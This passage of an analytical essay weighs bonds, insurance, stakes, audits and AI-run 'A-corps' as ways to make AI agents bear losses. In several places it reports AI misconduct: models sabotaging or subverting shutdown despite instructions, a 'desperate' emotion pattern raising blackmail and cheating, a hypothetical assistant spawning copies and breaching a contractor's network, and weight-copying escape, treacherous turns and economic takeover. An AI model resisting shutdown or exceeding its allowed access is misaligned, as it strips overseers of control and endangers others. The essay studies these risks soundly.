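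Metzinger's warning applies to one of Hu and Rong's suggestions. They propose research that would connect emotion patterns like those in Claude to an external penalty, in a system that keeps learning. If the parts-buying agent placed a harmful order, it would receive something like a distress signal, which would have a lasting effect on it. Hu and Rong acknowledge that Metzinger is worried about exactly such signals.

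They give three replies. First, their four conditions describe a mechanism, whether or not it involves feeling. Second, if developers deploy agents that can't receive consequences, people suffer instead, including workers who are blamed for failures they couldn't control. Third, they say only that high-stakes deployment requires a system that can receive consequences, not that anyone should build one, and anyone who finds this unacceptable can choose not to deploy. Until such a system exists, they would keep high-stakes agents tied to a human principal.

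The first part of the reply doesn't reduce the risk, because a system built to meet a theory's definitions might feel something even if those definitions leave feeling out. The second part is more persuasive, because Elish's "moral crumple zones" are real and unfair. But making the agent suffer doesn't heal the person injured by a bad bracket or stop a manufacturer from blaming a junior buyer. It could add another victim, or 1,000 more if 1,000 manufacturers ran copies of the agent.

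The third part is reasonable, but it removes much of the reason to build such systems. If people can decline to deploy an agent, they can also deploy it with less authority, so that its mistakes do little damage. And if Arbel and colleagues are right that penalties can deter a system that feels nothing, developers can try to make penalties work without trying to create anything like pain.

Using distress as a penalty could also make an agent behave worse. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern made Claude more likely to blackmail and cheat, so a distressed agent might hide its next mistake instead of preventing it. If a smaller budget or narrower permissions would make the agent just as careful, its developer has no good reason to use distress.

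## How to set an authority limit with bonds and insurance

The simplest workable rule is to cap the loss an AI agent can cause at the amount of money someone has set aside to cover it. One way to do this is with a bond, money or another asset that a person or company posts in advance and forfeits if a specified harm occurs. A bond works even if the agent can't bear any loss, because the loss falls on whoever posted the bond. Since someone else already holds the bond, whoever posted it can't avoid paying by going bankrupt or trading under a new name.

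### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care. Someone who owns $50,000 loses the same amount whether he causes $50,000 of harm or $2,000,000, so he has no financial reason to prevent the larger harm rather than the smaller one.

In the parts-buying example, skipping the $3,000 safety check raises the monthly chance of a $2,000,000 injury by 2 in 1,000, which adds $4,000 in expected harm. But suppose the manufacturer runs the agent through a subsidiary whose only asset is a $50,000 bond. By skipping the check, the subsidiary saves $3,000 and expects to lose only an extra $100 a month from its bond (0.002 × $50,000).

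| Bond | Extra expected forfeiture each month from skipping the check | Does the subsidiary run the check? | Part of a $2,000,000 injury left unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $100 | No | $1,950,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $2,000 | No | $1,000,000 |
| $1,500,000 | $3,000 | Either choice costs the same | $500,000 |
| $2,000,000 | $4,000 | Yes | $0 |

The bond must reach $1,500,000 to deter the subsidiary from skipping the check, and $2,000,000 to compensate the victim in full.

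The $2,000,000 bond is also easier to set, because the regulator needs to know only the largest loss. To work out that $1,500,000 is enough, the regulator has to know what the check costs and how many injuries it prevents. Once the bond covers the largest loss, the subsidiary bears the whole cost of an injury, so it has the right incentive for every precaution, including ones the regulator doesn't know about.

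Shavell also pointed out that judgment-proof parties have little reason to buy insurance. Without the check, the subsidiary with $50,000 expects to lose 0.003 × $50,000 = $150 a month. An insurer covering the whole injury would have to charge at least 0.003 × $2,000,000 = $6,000 a month to break even. The subsidiary would be paying mainly to protect other people, and it won't do that unless a law or a customer requires it.

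A large manufacturer that is certain to pay for every injury already faces the full $4,000, so a bond barely changes its incentives. Bonds matter most when the company behind an agent is small, can move its assets out of reach, or might disappear.

### Cutting authority to fit the bond

If the subsidiary can't raise $2,000,000, it can instead reduce the agent's authority until $50,000 is enough. The limit has to apply to the possible loss, not the agent's spending. The subsidiary could block the agent from buying any load-bearing part but let it buy packaging, where the worst mistake might delay a customer's shipment and cost $10,000.

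Small losses also add up. Five packaging orders that could each cost $10,000 use up the whole bond, so a sixth has to wait until one of them arrives safely. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) similarly proposes a market for AI agents in which the total penalties on an agent's open contracts cannot exceed its ceiling.

The money has to stay in place for as long as the harm could appear. Someone will notice the wrong box within a week, but a weak bracket might crack after three years. Suppose the manufacturer posts $2,000,000 to back three years of unchecked orders. The chance of at least one injury in that time is about 10%, and the chance of two or more, which would exhaust the bond, is about 0.5%. A bond equal to the largest single loss is therefore enough only if the manufacturer tops it up after each claim or the agent stops buying until the manufacturer does.

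### Whose money is at risk

If the agent's owner posts the bond, the owner, rather than the agent, risks losing money. The bond is still useful when the owner can make the agent safer, for example by paying for the check. It is less useful when the danger comes from a fault that only the developer can fix, such as a tendency to misread load ratings.

Splitting the bond between the owner and the developer can weaken their incentive to take precautions. If each posts $1,000,000, the victim still gets paid in full. But skipping the check adds only $2,000 a month to each company's expected losses, so neither would spend $3,000 on it unless they agreed to share the cost. If they are unlikely to agree, the company that can take the most important precaution should post at least $1,500,000 of the total.

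Some researchers want the agent to pledge something of its own. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) imagines agents that hold their own digital wallets and trade independently of people. Xu accepts that nobody can fine an agent "in any meaningful way" and that new agents have no assets to pledge, so an agent could instead pledge its "reputation capital", a public score based on past work that would fall if it defaulted. A lower score might reduce the agent's future business, but it would pay nothing to a person injured by a bad bracket, so reputation can't replace a bond where victims need compensation.

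*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy in which agents with different owners make contracts on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The agents post stakes, which are deposits they can lose for misconduct, and every agent can be traced to a human who ultimately receives its rewards and penalties. Agents may write many of the rules for their own work, but humans set the minimum stakes. This division is sensible because agents that could vote on their own stakes might vote to lower them.

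### Escrow, collateral and underwriting

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents the most detailed payment scheme, the Agentic Risk Standard, designed for people who hire AI agents. The scheme treats tasks differently depending on what the customer could lose.

If an agent is making a slide deck, the customer can lose little more than the fee, so a third party holds the fee in escrow and releases it only when the work passes an evaluation. Escrow isn't enough when the agent needs control of the customer's money before anyone can check the result, as in currency trading. An underwriter can then promise to cover losses in return for a premium, and may require the company providing the agent to post collateral.

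In one example, a customer wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. He puts a $2 fee into escrow and pays the underwriter a $0.20 premium. The provider posts $1 in collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the provider can lose its collateral, and the underwriter pays the customer's loss up to an agreed limit. If the provider refuses to post collateral, the exchange can go ahead only if the customer explicitly accepts the whole risk.

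Once the customer has paid for cover, the scheme also lets the underwriter approve the release of the money in the customer's place. If an AI assistant is acting for the customer, the assistant must approve the release as well.

Outsiders get much less from the scheme, because only the customer who ordered the job can file a claim. For the parts-buying agent, that customer is the manufacturer, so the scheme would have to change before it could pay someone injured by a bracket.

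Hua and colleagues suggest a simple way to set the collateral and the premium:

collateral = s × amount at risk

premium = estimated chance of failure × (1 − s) × amount at risk × (1 + markup)

Here s is a share that rises along an S-shaped curve, from almost 0 for safe jobs to almost 1 for dangerous ones. Suppose a job puts $10,000 at risk, the markup is 20%, and the curve reaches one half when the estimated chance of failure is 10%. With a fairly steep curve, the terms would be:

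| Estimated chance of failure | Provider's collateral | Customer's premium |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $180 | $236 |
| 10% | $5,000 | $600 |
| 20% | $9,933 | $16 |

The premium is highest for moderately dangerous jobs. It is close to zero for the most dangerous job because the provider's own money covers almost the entire loss. A provider that knows its agent is unreliable will probably refuse those terms, so offering them can help screen out unreliable agents.

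Rare harms are harder to price. In the model, the underwriter sometimes misses a real danger and sometimes raises a false alarm, so that

estimated chance = true chance × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − true chance) × false-alarm rate

Suppose the underwriter misses 10% of real dangers and wrongly flags 1% of safe cases. Without the safety check, the true chance of an injury is 0.3% a month, but the underwriter estimates about 1.27%. With the check, the true chance is 0.1% and the estimate is about 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true chance. Before any collateral or markup, covering a $2,000,000 injury would cost $25,340 a month without the check and $21,780 with it. The fair prices are $6,000 and $2,000. The manufacturer would still save $3,560 on its premium by running the $3,000 check, but it would probably go without coverage if it were allowed to.

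Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs under the scheme and measured customers' losses, the underwriter's solvency and the friction that collateral creates. They didn't try to match real failure rates, so the simulation can test how the rules fit together but can't predict how much real customers would gain.

Its simulated customers decide whether to buy cover by looking at 100 of the agent's past jobs, with some random error added. If the true failure rate were 3 in 1,000, about 74% of those samples would contain no failures. Most customers would see little reason to pay for protection, so voluntary cover is likely to work worst for rare disasters.

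### How large a stake must be

An agent might also cheat on purpose. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either keep earning honest fees or steal some of the money it handles and start again under a new name.

In their baseline, the agent earns a fee of 6% of the value it handles and could steal 70% of it. Suppose it handles $100,000 in each period. Theft brings in $70,000 once, while honesty brings in $6,000 every period. If the agent values each period's income at 90% of the previous period's, all its future fees are worth $60,000 and theft pays better. If it values them at 95%, they are worth $120,000 and honesty pays better. (This leaves out the cost of doing good work and whatever the agent earns after starting again.)

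A good reputation attracts more business, which raises the value of both options. In the 90% case, doubling the business doubles the advantage of theft from $10,000 to $20,000. Gatta and colleagues prove that a better reputation can therefore increase an agent's incentive to cheat when reputations change slowly.

Abandoning a bad name is a punishment only if a new one takes time to become valuable. In the paper's numerical solutions, cheating was generally profitable in fewer situations when a cheat had to start with an almost blank record than when it kept part of the old one. A deposit helps when new names are easy to get, because a cheat that abandons its name still loses the deposit.

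However, a stake ties up money that an honest agent could use elsewhere. Suppose the agent values a dollar received next period at 95 cents today, and each dollar of stake costs it 7.5 cents a period in lost earnings. Those lost earnings have a present value of $1.50, which is more than the $1 a thief would forfeit. For an agent with a lot of business, raising the stake then makes honesty less attractive compared with theft. If the lost earnings were 2.5 cents a period, their present value would be only 50 cents, and raising the stake would help deter theft.

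Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the limiting case where reputations don't change, raising the stake never makes theft the better choice for an agent that previously preferred honesty. The proof assumes that the stake costs the agent less than it earns in fees, and they leave open what happens when it doesn't. The obvious way to reduce that cost is to let the stake earn interest while it is locked up.

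They also find that honest agents put less effort into their work as the stake rises, because the cost of the stake makes extra business less profitable. This finding may not apply to a bond that also pays for careless mistakes, such as ordering the wrong bracket. In their model, an agent loses its stake only for cheating and never for poor work, while such a bond would give the agent's owner a direct reason to prevent mistakes.

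The required stake depends heavily on how often cheats get caught. With the baseline numbers and a 5% cost of idle money, a stake of about 62% of the value handled removes the immediate gain from theft. For high-risk tasks, Ruan and Zhang call for about 3.76 times a measure of the task's value. Detection may explain part of the difference, because Gatta and colleagues assume that a cheat always loses its stake. If a thief could take and keep a task's full value, a stake of 3.76 times that value would make theft unprofitable on average as long as the thief lost the stake more than about 27% of the time.

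### Limits based on audits instead of money

Baxi would base an agent's budget on how reliably it behaves under pressure. Auditors would test whether it follows its instructions when they are heavily compressed, whether it rejects invented facts, and how it responds to counterarguments and pressure in ethical dilemmas. Each result places the agent in a tier, and the lowest of the three tiers sets its budget.

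A certificate loses value over time, auditors can retest the agent at random, and any change to the model cancels the certificate. An agent can't get around its limit by passing work to a better-rated agent, because the weakest agent's limit applies to the whole chain.

Under this approach, a small company with a reliable agent could earn a large budget without posting much money. But an audit only makes harm less likely and provides no money to compensate the victim. Baxi mentions bonds and escrow as possible ways to enforce the budgets, but leaves their design to later work.

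Baxi offers three proofs, but they are less reassuring than they seem. The first shows that an agent's exposure can't exceed its budget, but it counts only the penalties written into contracts. For example, a $50,000 budget allows ten contracts to supply brackets if each carries a $5,000 penalty. If each contract led to a $2,000,000 injury, the harm would total $20,000,000.

Another proof shows that agents gain more by becoming robust than by becoming more capable. This result follows from the assumption that capability doesn't affect which work an agent wins or what it earns.

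The remaining proof, that the market's average safety weighted by exposure never falls as the market grows, is wrong. Suppose the market has one agent with an exposure of $100 and a robustness of 0.9, and a new agent joins with an exposure of $10 and a robustness of 0.5. The average falls from 0.90 to about 0.86. The tier system limits the damage weak newcomers can do, but it can't stop them from lowering the average.

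The evidence behind all these designs is still theoretical or experimental:

| Design | What backs the agent's authority | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Escrow, collateral and an underwriter's promise | Published code and a simulation |
| Ruan and Zhang | A stake and a traceable human owner | An experiment in an artificial economy of 50 to 1,000 agents, designed to test cooperation and governance rather than the size of the stake |
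| Gatta and colleagues | A stake in proportion to the value handled | Proofs and numerical solutions |
| Baxi | Audited robustness | Proofs under idealised assumptions, one of them faulty |

None of this shows that posted money makes agents safer when they work for real customers.

### What insurance adds and what it takes away

Insurance can pay for a large loss without anyone locking up the full amount. If the manufacturer could earn 6% a year on its money elsewhere, a $2,000,000 bond that pays no interest costs it $10,000 a month. With the safety check in place, the expected cost of injuries is $2,000 a month, so an insurer could charge much less than $10,000 and still make a profit.

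But insurance can also remove the reason to be careful. What happens depends on whether the insurer can see the check:

- If it can, it could charge $6,000 a month without the check and $2,000 with it. The manufacturer saves $4,000 by spending $3,000, so it runs the check.
- If it can't, the premium is the same either way. The manufacturer saves $3,000 by skipping the check, and the insurer pays for the extra injuries.

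The usual remedy is a deductible, which is the part of each loss that the customer pays. As with the bond, the deductible must be more than $1,500,000 to make the manufacturer run the check. The insurer would then cover less than $500,000 of the injury. A small company couldn't pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

Insurance works best when the insurer can monitor the agent. This may be easier with software than with people, since a purchasing system can record every check automatically. The insurer would need access to records that the manufacturer can't edit. It might also demand the right to suspend the agent when checks stop, which would give some of the authority to the party carrying the risk.

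A surety bond is somewhere between a bond and insurance. Another company, the surety, promises to pay the victim and then recovers the money from the business that caused the loss. Surety bonds are common in construction, where they protect the client if a contractor fails to finish the job. The business remains exposed to the loss, but only up to the amount the surety can recover from it, so a careful surety examines the business or asks for collateral before issuing the bond.

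Companies can buy some cover for AI failures, but the market is young. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, that covers legal claims arising when an AI tool performs worse than expected. But Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Insurers can use these to exclude bodily injury, so a manufacturer's ordinary liability policy might not pay if its agent bought a dangerous bracket that injured someone.

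### Laws that require the ability to pay

Some laws already make permission to operate a risky machine depend on the ability to pay for accidents. California, for example, requires a manufacturer to show that it could pay $5 million in damages before it tests autonomous vehicles on public roads. The manufacturer can do this with insurance, a surety bond or proof that it can insure itself.

The requirement is more like a minimum than a ceiling, because a company needs the same $5 million whether it tests five cars or 500. That is $1 million per car for the smaller fleet and $10,000 for the larger. A flat amount may be reasonable if crashes are rare and unrelated, but less so if every car runs the same software, because one bad update could cause many crashes on the same day.

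Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company that wants to take legal responsibility for how a self-driving vehicle drives must be of good repute and good financial standing, and must be capable of carrying out its duties. The Act doesn't name a sum, so officials can ask for more from a company with a larger fleet, but applicants find it harder to know in advance how much will be enough. Money is only one of the conditions, so a rich company with a poor safety record could still fail.

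Both laws apply to vehicles, so they wouldn't cover the parts-buying agent. A similar law for AI agents would need a different unit of risk, since the number of agents is a poor measure of the harm they could do. One agent that buys brackets for a crane manufacturer may need more backing than 1,000 agents that buy printer paper.

### Losses that a bond can't cover

A bond can pay to replace a damaged ceiling, but it can't restore a lost leg or a life. Courts put a price on such harms because some payment is better than none, and a high price gives companies a reason to prevent them. But victims may reasonably feel that no sum is enough, so where people could be badly hurt, a bond should accompany basic safety rules.

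Other losses are too large to cover. Suppose an agent had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each month of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss would be $10,000 a month, which many companies could afford, but hardly any could post $10 billion. Under a strict ceiling, the agent would get no authority to take that risk, however useful the agent was. Its owner would have to make the disaster impossible, or a government would have to decide that the benefits justified leaving part of the loss uncovered.

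Hua and colleagues restrict their scheme to financial losses. They also observe that customers who can't cap their losses will probably give agents only low-stakes work. That is a reasonable response when the customer is the one at risk, but it doesn't protect outsiders, who don't choose what the agent does.

Losses that occur together can also exhaust a fund that looks large enough. Suppose an insurer sets aside $2,000,000 to back 50 manufacturers that all use copies of the same agent. If a shared fault injures one person at each firm and each victim claims $2,000,000, the claims total $100,000,000 and each victim receives only $40,000.

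Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío (2026), in *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, analyse the same problem in cryptocurrency markets, where one deposit can back promises to several services. In a simple version of their model, how widely the total claims vary (their variance) is proportional to

(total amount promised)² × [r + (1 − r) × concentration]

where r is the correlation between failures. If a fund divides its money equally among 50 promises, the concentration is 1/50. When failures are unrelated, this cuts the variance to 2% of what it would be if the fund put everything behind a single promise. When the correlation is 0.5, it cuts the variance only to 51%, because so many of the failures still arrive together.

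The danger is much greater if the fund backs all 50 promises in full with the same money. It has then promised 50 times as much, and with a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1,275 times that of a single promise. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated stress tests, letting funds reuse their deposits more freely multiplied their rewards by 2.47 when failures were strongly related, but multiplied the average claims in the worst 1% of cases by 3.77. A fund manager paid from the rewards would be tempted to accept that trade.

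An insurer of AI agents should ask which underlying model each customer uses, and limit how much of its business depends on any one model.

### Disputes over fault

Someone has to decide whether a bond is forfeited. In the currency example, a bank receipt may be enough to decide. When a bracket breaks, fault can be harder to establish, because the agent may have ordered the wrong part, the supplier may have mislabelled it, or the customer may have overloaded it. Baxi avoids such disputes by allowing only tasks for which software can verify success, but this excludes many of the jobs people want agents to do.

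If an arbiter sometimes rules wrongly, it takes a larger bond to deter a manufacturer from skipping the safety check. Suppose the manufacturer forfeits its bond only when the arbiter finds that it skipped the check. With a perfect arbiter, a manufacturer that skips the check forfeits its bond in 3 months out of 1,000, and one that runs it never does, so any bond above $1,000,000 would deter skipping. If the arbiter instead wrongly clears 30% of manufacturers that skipped the check and wrongly blames 20% of those that ran it, the forfeiture rates become 2.1 and 0.2 months out of 1,000. Skipping then adds only 1.9 forfeitures per 1,000 months, so the bond must exceed about $1,580,000.

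A simpler rule would make the manufacturer forfeit the bond after any injury from a wrong part, whether or not it ran the check. More victims would then receive compensation, and nobody would have to argue about whether the manufacturer was careful, though they might still argue about whether the part was wrong. The arbiter should not be the agent's provider or the underwriter, since each saves money by rejecting claims.

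### Authority for those who can afford it

A rule that ties authority to the amount of money posted gives more authority to people with more money. Two equally careful manufacturers, one larger than the other, might each need a $2,000,000 bond. If the larger firm can borrow at 4% a year and the smaller at 12%, the bond costs the larger firm about $6,700 a month and the smaller one $20,000. The smaller firm may have to give up its agent even though the agent is no more dangerous than the larger firm's.

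Large multiples make the problem worse. If the stake is 3.76 times a task's value, an agent must lock up $37,600 to take on a $10,000 task. If the task takes a month and pays $200, an agent whose capital costs 4% a year spends about $125 to fund the stake and makes a profit. At 12%, funding the stake costs about $376, so the agent loses money however well it works. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that only agents with cheap capital can sensibly take on such tasks, and suggest letting agents pool their stakes.

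Pooling makes the stake affordable but reduces each member's exposure to the losses it causes. If 50 manufacturers share every loss equally, a manufacturer whose agent causes a $2,000,000 injury pays only $40,000 of it. Skipping the safety check then adds $80 a month to its own expected losses, less than with the $50,000 bond. A pool can deter carelessness only if its members inspect one another or charge careless members more, much as an insurer would.

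Insurance is probably the better option for small firms, since a well-informed insurer bases its premium on the risk rather than the customer's wealth. Audits could help a careful small firm prove that it deserves a low premium. Where neither is available, regulators could let small firms use agents for tasks with small possible losses, and raise the limits as the firms build up evidence and savings.

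A defender of bonds can reply that the rule is meant to protect people from losses that nobody could repay, not to reward wealth, and that a victim is no better off because the company that injured her was poor. This is a strong reply to a firm that wants to buy load-bearing brackets with only $50,000 to cover losses, but a much weaker one if the rule gives a rich company authority merely because it can pay.

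Suppose the safety check cost $5,000 a month instead of $3,000. A manufacturer with a full $2,000,000 bond would skip it, because the check would prevent only $4,000 of expected harm. Anyone injured would receive full compensation, but the outsiders would face three times the risk without having agreed to it.

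## Companies run by AI systems as bearers of loss

A bond puts its owner's money at risk, but the AI agent it covers may still have nothing to lose. To change this, Arbel and colleagues propose the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a new kind of company that people would own but AI systems would run. The A-corp would hold money and other property in its own name, make contracts, and answer in court for harm. If its AI managers caused an injury, a court could take the property they were using to pursue their goals.

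### Thin and thick identity

Before a court can penalise an AI system, someone has to identify the system that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues imagine a person in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up their home internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in models from other companies, and in the process they connect the house to a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the programs no longer exist and the others deny responsibility.

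"Thin" identity ties an act to a human. Here the FBI could use it to find out who set each program to work, much as investigators can trace a payment because banks check their customers' identities. But that person may have taken every reasonable precaution, and then making her pay would prevent very little.

"Thick" identity picks out the AI actor itself, a lasting unit with coherent goals that a penalty could obstruct. The 17 copies might count as one actor or 17, depending on whether they share goals.

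An A-corp provides thin identity directly, because its human owners must appear on a public record. Nobody assigns its thick identity, which Arbel and colleagues expect to emerge over time as AI managers learn to share control only with systems that have the same goals.

### How an A-corp would work

Suppose the woman who owns the manufacturer moves its parts-buying into an A-corp.

1. She registers the A-corp in her name and gives it $300,000.
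2. She gives an AI manager the A-corp's private key, a secret code that produces the digital certificate every binding act must carry.
3. The manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to subordinate AI systems. One may compare bracket suppliers but buy nothing, while another may spend up to $100 on packaging. The manager can cancel a token at any time.
4. A supplier that receives an order checks the certificate against a public register, much as a web browser checks that a site is genuine. An order that exceeds the token's limit fails the check.
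5. If a part injures someone, the victim sues the A-corp. Investigators can follow the certificate back through the tokens to the manager and the owner.

An ordinary company can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who acted outside his job. An A-corp would have no such defence, because the law would treat every act carrying its certificate as its own. This gives the manager a strong reason to issue tokens carefully.

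However, an act without a certificate would not count as the A-corp's act. This rule works for purchases, since a supplier can refuse an unsigned order, but less well for wrongs that need nobody's agreement, such as breaking into a supplier's database, which an agent would be unlikely to sign. Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would fail for accidents between strangers, for agents with false credentials and for businesses that prefer not to ask. They would eventually require AI agents that act in public to register and businesses to check them. Unregistered agents would then find it harder to trade, but investigators would still need other ways to trace unsigned acts.

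The owner would normally lose only what she had put into the A-corp. A court could make her pay more if she ordered the wrongdoing, mixed the A-corp's money with her own, or gave it too little money for its business.

### Why AI managers might guard the money

Arbel and colleagues base their case on what they call the resource constraint thesis. An AI system with almost any long-term goal needs resources, especially computing power, which it can't run without. If the A-corp holds those resources, a fine makes the goal harder to achieve. The managers therefore have a reason to prevent harm and to keep the A-corp's money away from AI systems with other goals.

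For example, suppose one copy of an AI model has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. If the first copy holds the A-corp's key, it might let the second copy find a taxi to the airport, but it wouldn't let that copy choose the flight.

Managers will sometimes trust the wrong system. Arbel and colleagues expect selection to eliminate the A-corps where this happens. Systems with conflicting goals will race to spend the A-corp's money until it can no longer buy computing power. The A-corps that survive will be those that happened to organise themselves around coherent goals.

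This argument has at least five premises, each of which researchers could test:

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI managers have goals that outlast a single task | Agents that work towards the same result for months, even after changes to their memory or model |
| They can't easily get resources elsewhere | Unregistered agents that try to buy or steal computing power and fail |
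| They foresee legal losses and avoid them | Agents with real budgets that take more care when liability rises |
| They can tell which other systems share their goals | Managers that correctly predict which subordinates would misuse a token |
| Badly run A-corps fail and well-run ones survive | Records from real A-corps showing that careless ones lose money and don't return under new names |

Some evidence supports the first premise. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, but finishing one task in a test is very different from pursuing a goal for years.

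To support the third premise, Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation in which language models face changing legal penalties, and they invite sceptics to try it. Like the experiments with stipulated pain, the simulation only describes losses to the models.

The fourth premise has less support. Arbel and colleagues cite research suggesting that some models can report their own goals. This ability might help a manager predict an exact copy of itself, but they concede it wouldn't reveal the goals of another company's model.

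The premise about failure is doubtful when serious harms are rare. Suppose 1,000 A-corps run the $3,000 monthly safety check and 1,000 skip it. Each starts with $300,000, and those that run the check break even. A single $2,000,000 injury bankrupts any of them. After five years, about 942 of the careful A-corps and about 835 of the careless ones survive. But each careless survivor has saved $180,000, so the careless group holds about $401 million and the careful group about $283 million. Selection has moved money towards the A-corps that skip the check, because the victims bear most of the cost of each injury.

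A manager might still run the check to protect the A-corp's future. Bankruptcy would cost it the $300,000 and all the business it expected to do later. If that business were worth more than $1.2 million to the manager, the manager would do better to run the check.

### Hu and Rong's objections

Hu and Rong call the A-corp the most rigorous proposal so far for giving AI systems an identity that is hard to copy, reset or abandon. But they deny that it would make those systems accountable, and give three reasons.

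One problem with fining an A-corp is that the fine reduces the company's bank balance but doesn't change the model that made the decision. The A-corp meets Hu and Rong's four conditions for receiving a consequence, but the models inside it make the decisions, and in Hu and Rong's view they don't meet those conditions. If a model misreads a load rating and the A-corp pays damages, the same model can misread the next one.

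Arbel and colleagues can still rely on their argument that an announced penalty deters without changing the model. They also suggest training whole A-corps, so that developers reward and penalise the same combination of systems that will later do the work. An A-corp could improve even without retraining. After it pays damages, its manager could cancel the faulty system's token and use a different model, just as a company can change its procedures without changing its staff.

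These replies answer much of the objection if the A-corp survives the fine and its manager can recognise the fault. If the manager also misreads load ratings, it may replace the subordinate and approve the same bracket again.

Hu and Rong also object that selection removes A-corps without teaching the AI systems inside them. When an A-corp goes bankrupt, copies of its models may carry on unchanged in many others. Arbel and colleagues expect developers to build models that are less likely to ruin their A-corps, users to find out which models manage well, and AI systems to learn from one another's failures. People do much of this learning, which is fine if the aim is to stop bad managers from being used. But people can learn only from the failures they see, and in the example above the careless A-corps look like the successful ones for years.

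Their remaining objection is that an AI system may not value the A-corp's survival. If the system's goal is to achieve something itself, the A-corp is only a means, and the system might do better to copy its weights elsewhere and leave the A-corp with the debts. Hu and Rong cite more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, in which several models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The most resistant model did so up to 97% of the time, even with explicit instructions to allow shutdown.

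Arbel and colleagues compare copied weights with no money to DNA in a test tube, which does nothing by itself. Companies that sell computing power would rather deal with an A-corp than with such a copy, because they can enforce a contract with an A-corp. If the manager gave its copy money, the manager would have less to use itself. Arbel and colleagues also expect that, over time, selection will favour AI systems whose goals concern the success of their own A-corp.

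This argument is fairly persuasive for an AI system that needs to trade for years, but much less so for one that has nearly finished its task or can steal computing power. The shutdown trials support both sides to some extent. A model that resists shutdown to finish a task is treating the ability to run as valuable, as the resource argument requires, but it is also disobeying a direct instruction.

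The account of thick identity creates a further difficulty when copies of one model run different A-corps. Arbel and colleagues say that their proposal can govern copies that care about one another as long as those copies belong to the same A-corp. But suppose copies of one model run 50 A-corps for different owners, and all share the goal of driving a rival supplier out of business. If it doesn't matter to them which copy succeeds, one A-corp could break the law, achieve the goal and go bankrupt. The penalty would fall on only one of the 50 companies, although their shared goal made them a single actor in that respect. Registration fees might discourage an owner from creating needless A-corps, but they wouldn't stop separate owners from choosing the same model.

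### Treacherous turns and the gradual loss of control

AI safety researchers worry about a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp could supply the money such a system needs. Arbel and colleagues reply that an A-corp's resources would be visible to the authorities, who could confiscate them. Honest trade would also give AI systems more to lose by rebelling, and other A-corps that profited from trade would have a reason to stop a rebel.

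Confiscation would work only if the authorities acted before the system could resist them, and until then they would see only good behaviour. Relying on A-corps to restrain one another also assumes that they have different goals. If copies of the same model ran most of them, the others might join one that rebelled.

A slower danger is that A-corps could come to own much of the economy without breaking any law. Arbel and colleagues answer that, without A-corps, the profits from AI may go to the few companies that develop it. Governments could tax A-corps and spend the money on people who lose their jobs or a basic income for everyone. Voters could ban A-corps from critical industries or let them grow only as they proved trustworthy.

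Alexander and Caviola (2026) also warn in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that AI systems could use property and contract rights to accumulate power, although they think a sufficiently powerful system might do so without legal status. Taxes and size limits would help, but both rely on people keeping political control as their share of the economy shrinks. A-corps that owned half the economy could afford a lot of lobbying, so setting the limits while A-corps were still small would be much safer.

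### Electronic persons and the laws against them

Lawmakers considered making machines liable for harm well before current AI agents existed. The European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission, in a resolution on robotics, to consider whether the most sophisticated robots could eventually become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary of the resolution, records a vote of 451 to 138 in favour, with 20 abstentions.

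Electronic personhood was only one of several options, including compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Members also agreed that responsibility had to lie with a human for the time being. They wanted the trainer's responsibility to grow with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. This is close to matching exposure to authority, except that a person bears the exposure for authority the machine gains.

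Some American lawmakers and legal experts fear that a machine with legal personality would shield the people behind it, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. The law professor Lynn LoPucki has gone further and called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime.

Owners have used ordinary companies to avoid personal liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case cited by Arbel and colleagues, a taxi from Carlton's fleet hit a pedestrian. Carlton had divided the fleet among ten companies with two taxis each. The state's highest court held that the company's lack of money was not enough reason to make him pay personally. A-corps would at least have named owners and some assets, but an owner could split her agents among ten A-corps in the same way unless the law required a minimum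 amount of capital or insurance.

Many American legislators want to rule out AI personhood. Alexander and Caviola count bills in 12 states since 2022, and four of the bills have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), the Oklahoma House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and the sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI".

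Existing laws may not prevent A-corps. The legislation tracker FastDemocracy dates Tennessee's law to April 28, 2026, and describes it as excluding AI, software and machines from the legal meaning of "person". But a corporation is still a person under the Tennessee General Assembly's *House Bill 849*, and in an A-corp the corporation would hold the property. Alexander and Caviola note that these laws don't address whether non-persons may run a company. This gap is striking in Tennessee because the sponsors had complained about AI chief executives, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Tennessee and Wyoming even recognise some organisations governed by software, although Delaware requires the directors of an ordinary corporation to be human.

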